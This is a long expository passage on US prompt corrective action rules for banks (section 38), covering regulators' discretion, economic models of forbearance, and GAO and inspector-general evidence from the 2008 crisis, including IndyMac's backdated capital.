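Regulators have the least room to soften duties that fall on the bank itself. These duties apply as soon as the bank has notice of its capital tier, so they restrict the bank even if the regulator does nothing. In the early 1980s, an insolvent thrift could keep growing unless its regulator intervened.

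The law defines some of the regulator's duties more precisely than others. It sets a 90-day deadline for dealing with a critically undercapitalized bank, but the duty to "closely monitor" a bank is vague. The regulator must also take at least one action from a list against a significantly undercapitalized bank. The list ends with any other step the regulator thinks would work better than those listed, so a lenient regulator may be able to satisfy the duty with something mild. It would still have to take the three presumed actions or determine that they would not help.

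Section 38 leaves regulators' other powers intact, so they can always do more than it requires, but they can't use those powers to do less.

### Thresholds, renewals and certificates

Regulators get much of their discretion from the power to set most of the thresholds. In the earlier example, the bank's first loss left it with total capital of 7.71 percent of risk-weighted assets, below the minimum of 8 percent. If regulators lowered the minimum to 7.5 percent, the bank would count as adequately capitalized and would not have to limit its growth or file a recovery plan. An agency could also drop the leverage limit or the risk-based requirement if it decided that the measure was no longer appropriate and the other banking agencies agreed.

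The Federal Home Loan Bank Board did something similar when it lowered the thrifts' capital requirement in the early 1980s. Only the bottom tier is protected against this, by a floor of 2 percent. If regulators cut the minimum leverage ratio from 4 percent to 3 percent, the highest closure threshold they could normally choose, 65 percent of that minimum, would fall to 1.95 percent, but the floor would still apply.

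Regulators have some influence even over the bottom tier, because their own regulations, not section 38, define tangible equity. Another part of the 1991 Act limits how far they could adjust the figures, because it requires banks' reports to follow accounting standards at least as strict as generally accepted ones. An agency must also issue a public regulation to change its thresholds, which makes them hard to use to spare one particular bank.

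A regulator can spare a single bank by using the documented alternative to receivership, if the FDIC agrees. The FDIC's enforcement manual gives the example of a bank awaiting regulatory approval for a deal that will recapitalize it while it stays open. Waiting a few weeks for such a deal could easily cost the insurance fund less than closing the bank.

Each decision to wait lapses after at most 90 days, so a long delay requires several decisions. A regulator would need at least three documented decisions in a row, each with the FDIC's agreement, to keep the bank that had notice on April 30, 2027, open until April 24, 2028.

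The FDIC has good reason to scrutinize a delay by the OCC or the Federal Reserve, since its insurance fund would bear any extra loss. But the FDIC also supervises many banks itself, and for those banks no second agency has to agree to a delay.

If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter used for the 270-day test, the conditions become much stricter. To keep it open, the regulator must determine, again with the FDIC's agreement, that the bank:

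- has positive net worth
- has substantially complied with an approved plan that requires its capital to improve consistently
- is profitable, or has rising earnings that the regulator expects to last
- is reducing its bad loans as a share of all its loans

The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must then certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. The requirement of positive net worth is easy to meet, since one dollar of equity is enough, but few banks that have spent most of a year in the bottom tier could meet the other conditions. Kane argued that officials delay closures so that the losses surface after they have left office. Certification makes delay less attractive because it ties the decision to two named people.

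Most of the rules for the lower tiers don't apply to a bank that the FDIC already runs as conservator, or to a bridge bank, which the FDIC sets up to keep a failed bank's business going until it finds a buyer.

### The systemic risk exception

A separate exception concerns how the FDIC handles a failed bank. Under section 13 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the FDIC must choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. If a failure would cost the fund $2 billion if the FDIC protected only insured deposits and $5 billion if it protected everyone, the FDIC would have to let the uninsured depositors take losses.

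After consulting the President, the Treasury Secretary can lift this requirement by determining that following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that another course would avoid or reduce the harm. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must first recommend the step in writing. The FDIC then recovers the fund's loss through a special charge on the industry, and GAO must review the decision. A 2010 law confined the exception to banks already in receivership. Regulators used the exception in 2023 to protect every depositor at two failed banks.

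The systemic risk exception doesn't suspend the capital tiers or extend the deadline for closing a bank. But it can weaken market discipline before a bank fails, because large depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to monitor their bank.

### Treating a bank as one tier lower

Subsection (g) lets a regulator treat a bank more strictly than its capital ratios require if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the regulator determines, after giving the bank notice and the chance of a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition. The second is that the bank's latest examination rated its asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity less than satisfactory and the bank hasn't corrected the problem.

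The effect depends on the bank's capital:

- A well-capitalized bank drops to adequately capitalized, and so faces the limits on brokered deposits and interest rates.
- An adequately capitalized bank may have to follow some of the rules for undercapitalized banks, such as the growth limit, but doesn't have to file a capital restoration plan.
- An undercapitalized bank may face any of the measures that regulators can order at a significantly undercapitalized one.

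Regulators can't use subsection (g) to reclassify a significantly undercapitalized bank as critically undercapitalized, so poor management or a shortage of cash can never trigger the 90-day deadline for closure. The FDIC's manual lists other grounds on which the FDIC can appoint itself receiver, including that a bank probably can't meet withdrawals or has concealed its records. These grounds permit the FDIC to close a bank but don't require it to.

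The procedure can also be slow. Under the manual, a bank normally has at least 14 days to respond to a proposed downgrade, though the FDIC can shorten this in urgent cases. If the bank asks for a hearing, the FDIC has 30 days to hold one and up to 60 days after the record closes to decide. A bank that contests the downgrade could therefore delay it for more than three months, which is longer than regulators normally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank.

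Supervisors also don't always use their discretionary powers. The FDIC's inspector general reviewed bank failures from 2008 and early 2009 and identified 12 banks where supervisors had applied the capital rules correctly but had not used their discretionary powers under sections 38 and 39.

### Checks on the regulators

Every determination or agreement that section 38 requires must be in writing. A regulator that decides not to cap a failing bank's deposit rates therefore leaves a record, although section 38 doesn't require the regulator to publish it.

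Material loss reviews are more public. They must cover how the agency supervised the bank and applied section 38, and anyone can request them under freedom of information law. The agency may conceal customers' names, but it can't black out its internal deliberations or most confidential information about the bank, both of which it could normally withhold. GAO must also examine these reviews and recommend improvements in supervision.

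Congress has changed how large a loss must be to require a review. Until 2010, the threshold was the greater of $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets. Congress raised it to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, then lowered it to $150 million for 2012 and 2013 and to $50 million from 2014. It can rise to $75 million for a year if an inspector general certifies that more than 30 reviews are likely and would hinder the office's other work. Higher thresholds keep the workload manageable, but the public learns less about each failure when many banks fail.

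The reviews carry no penalty, and an agency can reject their criticism. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OCC had acted about six months too late against Omni National Bank, which failed in 2009. The Comptroller denied that the process had been slow. A regulator that takes a chance on a weak bank faces no review if the bank causes no loss.

### Why bind regulators in advance?

Binding rules can be justified even when regulators are diligent and honest. Suppose that closing a troubled bank costs society $10 million, mostly in disrupted lending, and that leaving it open costs $6 million on average. A public-spirited regulator would leave it open, but bankers who expect this have less reason to be careful. If 20 percent of banks get into trouble when bankers expect leniency and only 5 percent when they expect closure, the average cost across all banks is $1.2 million per bank under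 leniency and $0.5 million under strictness.

The regulator would like to promise that it will close troubled banks. But when a bank gets into trouble, the regulator has good reason to break that promise, and bankers know it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) shows that it arises even with a benevolent government. In the paper's model, costly bankruptcy gives managers good incentives, so a government that can commit itself does best by not interfering with private contracts. A government that can't commit will be tempted to interfere later.

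The argument for a law like section 38 rests on four premises:

1. Bankers take fewer risks when they expect prompt closure. Thrifts with little capital did gamble in the 1980s, although Benston and Carhill found that many held back.
2. Regulators can't make a believable promise on their own. The thrift crisis is good evidence for this, and officials' worries about their careers make the problem worse.
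3. A statute makes the promise believable. Section 38 does make delay harder, but Congress can amend it and regulators can change most of the thresholds. A deadline also wouldn't have given FSLIC the money to close insolvent thrifts.
4. The trigger identifies the right banks. If reported capital lags behind a bank's real condition, even a strict rule will act too late. If it makes a sound bank look weak, the rule may close the bank needlessly.

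### Models in which waiting can be right

Some economists have built models in which a regulator does better by waiting. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005) consider entrepreneurs who borrow from banks for long-term projects and pledge collateral such as land. An entrepreneur can walk away with the project and give up only the land, so the value of the land limits what the bank can collect. If land prices collapse, depositors' claims on the bank lose value even though the projects are as good as before. Depositors may then want their money back, and repaying them would mean scrapping worthwhile projects.

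Deposit insurance can prevent this, but taxpayers will provide it only if the premiums they collect when prices hold up are enough, on average, to cover what they pay out in a collapse. Suppose a collapse would cost them $49 million. If its probability is 2 percent, a premium of $1 million is enough, because 0.98 × 1 equals 0.02 × 49. If the probability is 50 percent, the premium has to be $49 million, which may be more than anyone can collect from the borrowers.

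If a collapse was unlikely beforehand, the best policy is to insure depositors fully and let every project continue. If it was likely, taxpayers won't provide full insurance and some projects have to end early. Kocherlakota and Shim show that, at least in some cases, it is best to end those projects as soon as taxpayers know they will have to pay. Their main result assumes that liquidation isn't too costly.

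The model offers some support for patience after a real surprise, which the jump in interest rates in 1980 and 1981 may have been. But everyone in it agrees on the policy in advance, and taxpayers collect premiums in return. The policy is a conditional rule that gives regulators no freedom to improvise later. The model also leaves out the gambling that made insolvent thrifts so dangerous, because nobody in it can choose a riskier project. In practice, a regulator who wanted to delay could always claim that the shock had been a surprise.

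Kocherlakota and Shim also describe an earlier model by Shim in which the best policy is to choose at random which undercapitalized banks to close and which to rescue, but US law does not provide for random choice.

*Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) makes a different case for waiting. In its model, depositors are uninsured and rely on the regulator to keep unsound banks out of the market. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors learn that the regulator is worse at screening banks than they had thought. They may then withdraw money from other banks it supervises, even if those banks have no dealings with the closed bank and hold unrelated assets. Secretly keeping the weak bank open wastes resources but can prevent these runs.

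Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on the regulator's reputation. If the reputation is very good, the other banks will survive the closure anyway. If it is very poor, Morrison and White think the law should give the regulator little discretion or money and make it disclose any loans it makes to banks. Secret forbearance is best only between these extremes, and even then, people who expect a cover-up are less willing to deposit money.

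Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor reached the opposite conclusion in a 1993 model, in which the regulator cares about its own career and forbearance is never the best policy. The disagreement depends largely on the regulator's motives, which Congress can't know when it writes a law for whoever will hold the job decades later. Morrison and White's argument also has less force for a small bank whose depositors are nearly all insured.

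Early intervention can cause runs. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2017) studies a regulator that watches withdrawals and decides how many to tolerate before it steps in. If the regulator tolerates fewer withdrawals, depositors may run more often to get out before it acts. Section 38 uses capital as its trigger, but large depositors could react the same way when they see a bank approaching the bottom tier.

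These models give Congress reasons to allow exceptions for rare shocks and for closures that could spread panic, but not to leave each closure to a regulator's judgment. If regulators spare banks only when many are failing at once, each bank has an incentive to take the same risks as the others. The models largely leave out this drawback of exceptions for crises. Section 38's alternative to receivership is a reasonable compromise because it allows delay but makes regulators justify it again every 90 days.

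### Does discretionary supervision keep failing?

Section 38 leaves most decisions about banks above the capital minimums to supervisors. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who was a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026) that this kind of supervision is prone to occasional serious failures, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

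Part of his explanation is political, since hardly anyone lobbies for banks to lend less in good times. The banking agencies proposed guidance on commercial real estate lending in January 2006, and at a hearing that September, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. Supervisors' mistakes are also hard to see from outside. Banks complain when they think their examiners are too strict, but the public may not find out for years that examiners were too lenient.

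Tarullo's most original point is that when leaders try to make supervision tougher by giving examiners lists of priorities, examiners have less time for dangers that aren't on the lists. Examiners who want to advance work through the lists carefully. The threat of a critical material loss review does little to change this. Supervisors generally told Tarullo that a bank's failure was unlikely and distant, while departing from their leaders' priorities could hurt their careers immediately.

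A fair amount of evidence suggests that supervision fails repeatedly. Official reviews of the 2023 bank failures found shortcomings that had lasted for years under appointees of both parties. Inspectors general judged supervision slow and ineffective in 48 of the first 50 material loss reviews of banks that failed between 2007 and mid-2009. Four agencies had supervised those 50 banks, so the problem wasn't confined to one.

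But reviews of failed banks can't show how often supervisors prevented a failure, and hindsight makes supervisors' decisions look worse than they seemed at the time. Tarullo acknowledges both problems. He also thinks studies of broader samples of banks suggest, on the whole, that supervision has made banking safer. In one of these studies, Beyhaghi and colleagues used confidential supervisory data and found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. This finding supports Tarullo's political explanation better than the reviews do, because the study wasn't limited to failed banks.

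The evidence that supervisors relax in good times is stronger than the evidence that supervision fails even under a determined leader. Tarullo doesn't directly compare strict and lenient leaders, and he thinks the current leadership's lighter approach makes matters worse. His prediction of periodic failure is also loose enough that a decade without a crisis wouldn't refute it.

Tarullo also observes that supervisors don't seem to have delayed closing banks in the 2007–2009 crisis the way they did with thrifts in the 1980s. Section 38 may partly explain this, since it constrains regulators most on closure. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the government used public money to keep several very large banks from failing.

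A Supreme Court ruling on June 29, 2026 may weaken one of the checks in section 38. The Court struck down the law that protected the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to extend to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. A President who wanted to keep a failing national bank open could then pressure both of the officials who would have to agree.

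Tarullo wants to keep supervisors as well as rules. Regulators can measure a bank's capital but not its risk of failure, so a bank can satisfy the capital rules while becoming more dangerous. He argues that without supervisors to notice this, capital requirements would have to be considerably higher, which would reduce lending or push it towards unregulated firms. He thinks the most promising reform may be an AI system that searches supervisory data for weaknesses. Supervisors would have to investigate each weakness it flagged and report what they proposed to do about it.

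## Did the tiers reduce losses between 1992 and the 2008 crisis?

Regulators began applying the capital tiers in December 1992, and for most of the next fifteen years few banks got into enough trouble to test them. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 180 banks failed in 1992 but only 4 in 2004, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. More than 300 then failed by mid-2011.

### The quiet years

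The best evidence that the 1991 Act helped in the early years is that banks held more capital. American Banker's *Corrective Action Rules Working, Study Finds* reports that equity capital at US banks rose by 28 percent in the two years after Congress passed it. But the economy was also recovering from the 1990–91 recession, which made it easier for banks to retain profits and sell shares. Regulators were also phasing in the first risk-based capital requirements under the Basel Accord, an international agreement. An OCC working paper, *Risk-Based Capital, Portfolio Risk, and Bank Capital* (1994), studied the effect of those requirements on their own. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tiers from the effects of the recovery and the Basel requirements.

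Aggarwal and Jacques (1998) used a statistical model to isolate the effect of the tiers. A bank that has to hold more capital may make riskier loans to keep up its returns, and a bank with riskier loans may choose to hold more capital, so the model estimates capital and risk together, with an equation for each. Models of this kind measure a rule's effect by comparing banks near or below its thresholds with banks well above them. Both groups go through the same recovery, so the recovery alone should not produce a difference between them. Aggarwal and Jacques concluded that the tiers had led banks to raise capital and operate more safely.

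This is moderately good evidence about capital, although weak banks had other reasons to rebuild it in 1992, such as nervous investors. The evidence about safety is weaker because risk is hard to measure. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior* applied a similar model to banks in six countries between 1988 and 1995. It measured credit risk as risk-weighted assets divided by total assets. A bank that replaced ordinary business loans with speculative construction loans would look no riskier by that measure, because both had the same risk weight. Many small US banks made roughly this change before 2008.

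Some researchers doubted from the start that the thresholds would catch weak banks in time. In a 1995 study cited by GAO, David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King applied the new thresholds to the 1980s and found that most banks with a significant risk of failing between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalized. In 1996 Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that a troubled bank's reported capital often fell only after examiners made it recognize its losses.

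Two expensive failures supported these doubts. The First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, reported about $1.1 billion in assets and looked extremely profitable until examiners found in 1999 that it did not own about $515 million of the loans on its books. Early estimates put the cost to the insurance fund at about $800 million. Superior Bank, an Illinois thrift that failed in 2001, had sold packages of high-risk mortgages to investors and kept the riskiest part of each package. It valued those holdings optimistically, and most of its capital disappeared when it had to correct the valuations. Early estimates put the cost of that failure at about $500 million.

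Keystone's problem was fraud, and Superior's was a valuation that outsiders found hard to check; neither bank failed because of a recession. In both cases, the tiers had little effect until somebody corrected the reported capital.

The head of the OCC said in 2010 that prompt corrective action had contributed to the run of years without failures. It may have, but rising property prices would have kept most banks solvent anyway. During the same years, banks also made many of the construction loans that later ruined them.

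### What happened to 569 banks

GAO tracked every insured bank that fell into one of the three lowest tiers between January 2006 and September 2010, except for 13 institutions that stayed open with special government assistance. An average of fewer than 10 banks were in those tiers each quarter in 2006 and 2007, compared with about 132 from 2008 on.

| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks | Share |
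|---|---|---|
| Failed | 270 | 47% |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the problem list | 223 | 39% |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, often through a merger | 46 | 8% |
| Open, adequately capitalized and off the problem list | 30 | 5% |
| Total | 569 | |

Another 25 banks failed without first appearing in a lower tier.

Only 30 of the 569 banks had clearly recovered. The 46 that dissolved should also count as successes because they cost the fund little or nothing, which brings the total to 76, or 13 percent. The 223 banks in the second row were unresolved because GAO's study period ended during the crisis.

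In a companion study, the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General followed 489 banks that had been undercapitalized at some point between January 2006 and March 2010. By the end of 2010, 291 of them, or 60 percent, had failed.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the timing of GAO's study heavily influenced its results. The Federal Reserve argued that troubled banks failed to recover more because they couldn't raise capital than because the rule was ineffective. GAO answered that a period of distress is the most important test of such a rule. The agencies have a point about the unresolved cases, but their explanation also shows a weakness in the rule. Section 38's main remedy is to order a bank to raise capital, and investors are least willing to provide it when many banks need it at once.

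All 270 banks that failed after entering a lower tier cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at the 25 banks that had bypassed the lower tiers.

### Why the similar loss rates don't settle the question

Comparing those two medians is not a fair test of the rule, and neither is comparing GAO's means. The medians seem to show that the tiers made almost no difference. The means alone would make the tiers look harmful, since the average loss was 28.0 percent at banks that had entered them and 25.6 percent at the others.

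The two groups of banks differed from the start. GAO thinks the 25 may have had more capital, which would have kept them out of the lower tiers, but fewer assets they could sell quickly and less stable funding. They were also larger, with median assets of $372 million, compared with $263 million for the other group.

GAO tried to adjust for some of these differences by comparing banks with similar amounts of deposits, easily sold securities and bad loans, using several versions of the same model. After the adjustment, losses as a share of assets were 1 to 3 percentage points smaller at banks that had gone through the lower tiers. The difference was not statistically significant. If the tiers had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in either direction 24 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the version.

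With only 25 banks in the comparison group, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The 270 banks had average assets of $956 million, so saving 1 to 3 percent of assets at each would come to between $2.6 billion and $7.7 billion. GAO's result is compatible with savings of that size and with no savings.

A more basic problem with comparing only failed banks is that the rule may have prevented some failures. Suppose ten banks would fail without the rule, five at a cost of $10 million each and five at $30 million each, for a total of $200 million and an average of $20 million. Now suppose the rule gets the five milder cases to raise capital and survive, and trims the cost of the others to $28 million each. The total falls to $140 million, but the average cost of a failure rises to $28 million, so anyone who looked only at failed banks would conclude that the rule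 had made things worse.

The rule may also have reduced losses at banks that never entered the lower tiers. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid mandatory action. The comparison leaves out banks that did this and survived the crisis. Nobody can observe how many there were, so a claim that the rule had a deterrent effect is hard to disprove.

Regulators described other benefits that loss rates on failed banks would not reveal:

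- The tiers were a backstop when other enforcement was slow, for example because a bank was contesting an order.
- State officials, who had closed few banks since the 1980s and often faced pressure to wait, had a clear procedure to follow and a law to point to.
- The 90-day deadline gave the FDIC and possible buyers advance notice of a failure. They could inspect the bank's assets beforehand, and the FDIC said that this led to higher bids.

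The agencies also valued the power to dismiss managers and the limits on brokered deposits. GAO reports these as the agencies' opinions of a rule they administer and does not quantify any of the benefits. The effect of the deadline on bids is plausible but probably small, because the FDIC's resolution staff said the cost of a failure is largely fixed by the time the bank closes.

Some of the people GAO interviewed said the closure deadline may drive away capital that could save a troubled bank, because investors would lose their money if regulators closed the bank soon after they invested.

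### Falling through the tiers

Under section 38, milder measures have a chance to work before harsher ones begin only if a bank passes through the tiers one at a time, and many banks didn't. Of the 270 failed banks that entered the lower tiers, 162 were undercapitalized when section 38 first applied to them, 69 were already significantly undercapitalized and 39 were critically undercapitalized. Regulators therefore missed the first step, or the first two, at 40 percent of these banks.

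The inspectors general looked at 108 failures in more detail. Only 22 of the banks had passed through all three lower tiers, and 45 had been in just one of them. Twenty dropped straight from one of the top two tiers to the bottom one. Regulators called this drop the "cliff effect".

The failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed had typically become undercapitalized only 107 days before they closed. The deadlines for filing and reviewing a capital restoration plan add up to 105 days, so the typical bank failed at about the time its regulator was due to rule on its plan.

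Part of the explanation is the speed of the downturn. Forty-five national banks failed between January 2008 and July 2010, and a year before failing, nearly all of them held far more capital than the top tier requires. The Senate committee that wrote the 1991 Act had expected regulators to act at the "first sign of trouble", but capital falls only when a bank recognizes its losses, and banks were slow to do so. Between 2008 and late 2010, about half of the most poorly rated banks that the FDIC supervised had to make material corrections to a quarterly report, which usually lowered their capital.

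Supervisors often knew a bank was in trouble before the trouble showed in its capital. GAO examined 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically 631 days ahead. GAO also found that other indicators, such as bad loans, gave useful early warning. But regulators were slow to issue orders in response to their concerns. GAO used material loss reviews and similar reports on 136 failed banks to identify the first enforcement action against each one, excluding measures under section 38.

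| When the bank failed | First action in the last 90 days | First action in the last 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to June 2009 | about 28% | 50% |
| After June 2009 | about 8% | about 22% |

The improvement after June 2009 was large. Regulators may have learned from the first wave of failures, but the recession already under way also made orders against banks easier to justify. The inspectors general found that regulators usually issued formal orders before a bank became undercapitalized, though only after its finances had begun to decline.

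Regulators could also have acted earlier by treating badly run banks as if they were one tier lower. Between January 2006 and March 2010, only the OCC used this power, and it did so twice. Regulators could often get an ordinary enforcement order faster, especially if the bank agreed to it.

### Closing banks on time and still losing money

The last step, closing critically undercapitalized banks, worked much better. Of the 117 banks that reached that tier in the same period, regulators closed 105 within 90 days. They dealt with the other 12 in 91 to 129 days, within the extension the law allows. Some of the improvement since the thrift crisis must be due to the law, because regulators said that its "bright line" was easy for state officials and bankers to understand. The inspectors general also credit section 38 with limiting growth, dividends and risky funding at weak banks, so that fewer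 of them could gamble with insured deposits.

Losses were high despite prompt closure because the assets of failed banks were worth much less than their book value. A quarter before failure, the typical bank in the 2008 crisis still reported equity of 1.76 percent of assets, whereas banks that failed between 1980 and 1994 had reported minus 1.03 percent. But when the FDIC's advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the typical discount from book value was 36 percent. In total, the advisers marked down $175 billion of assets by $64.7 billion.

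Part of that discount arose because the advisers estimated what the assets would fetch in an immediate sale during a deep recession. The FDIC tried to get better prices by selling banks under agreements to share future losses with the buyer. Still, a cushion of 2 percent of assets is far too small to absorb an error of this size.

Suppose a bank reports assets of $100 million, owes its depositors $98 million and has $2 million of capital. Its regulator closes it the same day, as section 38 intends. If the assets sell for $75 million, the insurance fund still has to cover $23 million.

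### IndyMac's backdated capital

Banks' optimism accounts for much of the overvaluation, but in one important case a regulator helped a thrift report more capital than it had. The thrift was IndyMac Bank, a California lender that specialized in mortgages for borrowers who provided little proof of income. Its regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the Treasury bureau that took over supervising thrifts after 1989.

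In May 2008 IndyMac's auditor proposed accounting adjustments that would have left the thrift less than well capitalized at the end of March. The auditor would not sign off on the quarterly accounts without them. IndyMac's parent company put in $18 million that month, and OTS let the thrift record the money as if it had arrived by March 31.

The Treasury's inspector general found that IndyMac benefited by staying in the top tier, which let it keep taking brokered deposits without asking the FDIC for a waiver. It could also file its quarterly report on time, with the auditor's approval. IndyMac failed two months later, on July 11, with about $32 billion in assets. The inspector general put the expected cost to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion. He also concluded that OTS should have taken prompt corrective action sooner, and rejected regional officials' view that their supervision had been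 adequate.

The backdated money was less than 0.1 percent of IndyMac's assets. It mattered only because it kept the thrift above a capital threshold. The inspector general found that other thrifts had backdated contributions too. At one of them, the chief financial officer told examiners that keeping the top status was imperative because the thrift needed brokered deposits to stay liquid.

The backdating itself probably added little to the $10.7 billion loss. IndyMac had already made the bad mortgages, and an honest report would have restricted its funding only two months before it failed. The case is better evidence that a threshold can give a regulator who fears causing a failure a strong reason to help a bank stay above it. Losing the top tier can cut off a bank's funding and cause it to fail. OTS accepted a false date for one thrift, which had an effect similar to the Federal Home Loan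 Bank Board's changes to accounting rules for the whole thrift industry in the 1980s.

### Washington Mutual and the rescued banks

When Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history, its capital ratios still put it in the top tier. The savings institution had about $307 billion in assets and heavy losses on its home loans. Its customers withdrew $16.7 billion in the ten days after Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. OTS closed Washington Mutual on September 25 because it no longer had enough cash to meet its obligations. The FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase, and the insurance fund lost nothing.

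Washington Mutual is one of the 25 banks in GAO's study that failed without entering a lower tier. Three regulators told GAO that this was common early in the crisis at banks that suddenly ran short of cash. The outcome was excellent by the standard in section 38, but the tiers contributed little to it. OTS closed the bank under its general power to close banks that can't pay their depositors, and a large buyer happened to be ready. Washington Mutual's shareholders and many of its bondholders still lost heavily.

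Several even larger banks avoided failure because the government supported them. From late 2008 the Treasury invested in many banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Regulators used the systemic risk exception to protect Citigroup against losses on some of its assets and to let the FDIC guarantee new bank debt. They prepared similar protection for Bank of America but never put it into effect. The government also took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had their own capital tiers.

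These rescues limit what we can learn about the tiers from the crisis. Public capital raised a bank's reported ratios, so the bank could stay out of the lower tiers even if its own capital would have run out. Nobody knows whether regulators would have closed a critically undercapitalized Citigroup within 90 days. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get assistance or extra time. The evidence on how section 38 works in a crisis therefore comes almost entirely from small and medium-sized banks.

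### What did late closure cost?

Regulators could meet every deadline in section 38 and still close failing banks too late if the banks' books were wrong. In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) estimated the cost of these late closures. They examined when each of 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 would have closed under a capital measure that penalizes nonperforming loans, those whose borrowers have fallen well behind or stopped paying.

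Suppose a bank with $500 million of assets reports $25 million of capital, or 5 percent of assets. Borrowers have stopped paying on $40 million of its loans. If the bank will eventually lose $16 million on those loans and has set nothing aside for the loss, its real capital is $9 million, which is less than 2 percent of its remaining assets. The bank therefore belongs in the bottom tier, even though its reported capital places it in one of the top two.

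By measures of this kind, the failed banks had fallen below the 2 percent line an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Cole and White estimate that closing them earlier could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the failures cost the FDIC.

This is compatible with the finding that regulators closed 105 of 117 banks on time, because the two results measure different delays. The inspectors general counted from when a bank reported that it was critically undercapitalized, while Cole and White counted from when its bad loans implied that it was. Cole and White therefore want regulators to make banks recognize losses sooner.

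The $18.5 billion is an upper limit and probably too high as an estimate. Like the thrift studies that Kane and Yu criticized, it leaves out any bank that would have crossed the same line and then recovered. An earlier trigger would have closed some of those banks too, at a cost. The FDIC would also have had to sell many more banks in 2008 and 2009, when buyers were scarce. Even if the estimate is right, 63 percent of the losses would have remained.

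In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Verner (2026) lists Cole and White among researchers who blame delay for making crises more expensive, and describes the effectiveness of supervision as hotly debated. In Schilling's model, the fastest intervention can't both minimize public losses and be the best policy overall, which is a theoretical reason for caution about speed.

Delay can also harm people who have nothing to do with the insurance fund. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states where regulators showed more and less forbearance during the thrift crisis. States with more forbearance had more lending and real estate activity at first, but larger declines in property, credit and output after the policy ended in 1989. The estimates imply that a stricter policy could have prevented the 1990–91 recession.

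States with lenient regulators may have differed in other ways, so the study uses the spread of a type of bank charter in the 1800s to predict how much forbearance each state would see in the 1980s, rather than comparing states directly. This requires that the old charters affected the later economy only through forbearance, which is hard to prove over such a long period. The claim about the recession is therefore less certain than the general pattern of a boom followed by a deeper slump.

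### The two crises compared

The inspectors general compared losses to the insurance funds before and after the 1991 Act. The table gives losses as a percentage of the failed institutions' assets.

| Period of failure | All institutions | Commercial banks | Thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| 2006–2010 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.9 |

The loss rate at commercial banks more than doubled, although many economists had expected the Act to reduce it dramatically. But the figures for 2006–2010 exclude Washington Mutual. The other failures cost about $82 billion on assets of roughly $330 billion. Adding Washington Mutual's $307 billion of assets, with no loss, would lower the overall rate to about 13 percent, well below the rate for the earlier period. Because the result depends so heavily on one bank, it is a poor guide to whether the law worked. The FDIC also warned in 2011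 that its loss estimates could change over the following five to ten years.

A comparison of similar banks is more informative. *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) studied commercial banks in two seven-year periods, 1986–92 and 2007–13. It left out large banks, which the government might rescue, and banks less than about five years old, which are unusually risky. It tested how well each bank's balance sheet just before the crisis, and later changes in unemployment and house prices in its state, predicted failure and the cost of failure.

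Of all commercial banks, 7.6 percent failed in the first period and 5.7 percent in the second. The lower rate is surprising because the second crisis was more severe. National unemployment reached 10 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the recession of 1990–91. Small banks had also moved into riskier lending. At the banks that failed, loans for construction and land development had grown from 4 to 22 percent of assets.

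Balla and colleagues estimated how the banks of one period would have fared under the economic shocks of the other. The banks of 2006 would have failed at a much lower rate in the conditions of 1986–92, and the banks of 1985 would have failed more often in the conditions of 2007–13. Higher capital had offset much of the added risk from property lending. They conclude that the reforms reduced failures to the extent that banks held this capital because of the tiers and the Basel requirements.

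That condition matters because the two reforms arrived together and the study can't separate their effects. It also can't remove the effect of government help for banks in 2008 and 2009. Regulators had propped up some banks in the 1980s as well, so it is unclear which period looks better as a result.

The results for the cost of each failure were worse. The FDIC lost an average of 21.0 percent of a failed bank's assets in the first period and 26.3 percent in the second, after subtracting any capital left on the bank's books. Neither the growth in property lending nor the harsher economy explained the increase. An earlier version, *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015), gave larger banks more weight and put the losses at about 14 and 24 percent. The 2017 version lowered the 24 percent figure to 21.2 percent, which suggests the FDIC was right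 to warn that its early estimates might change.

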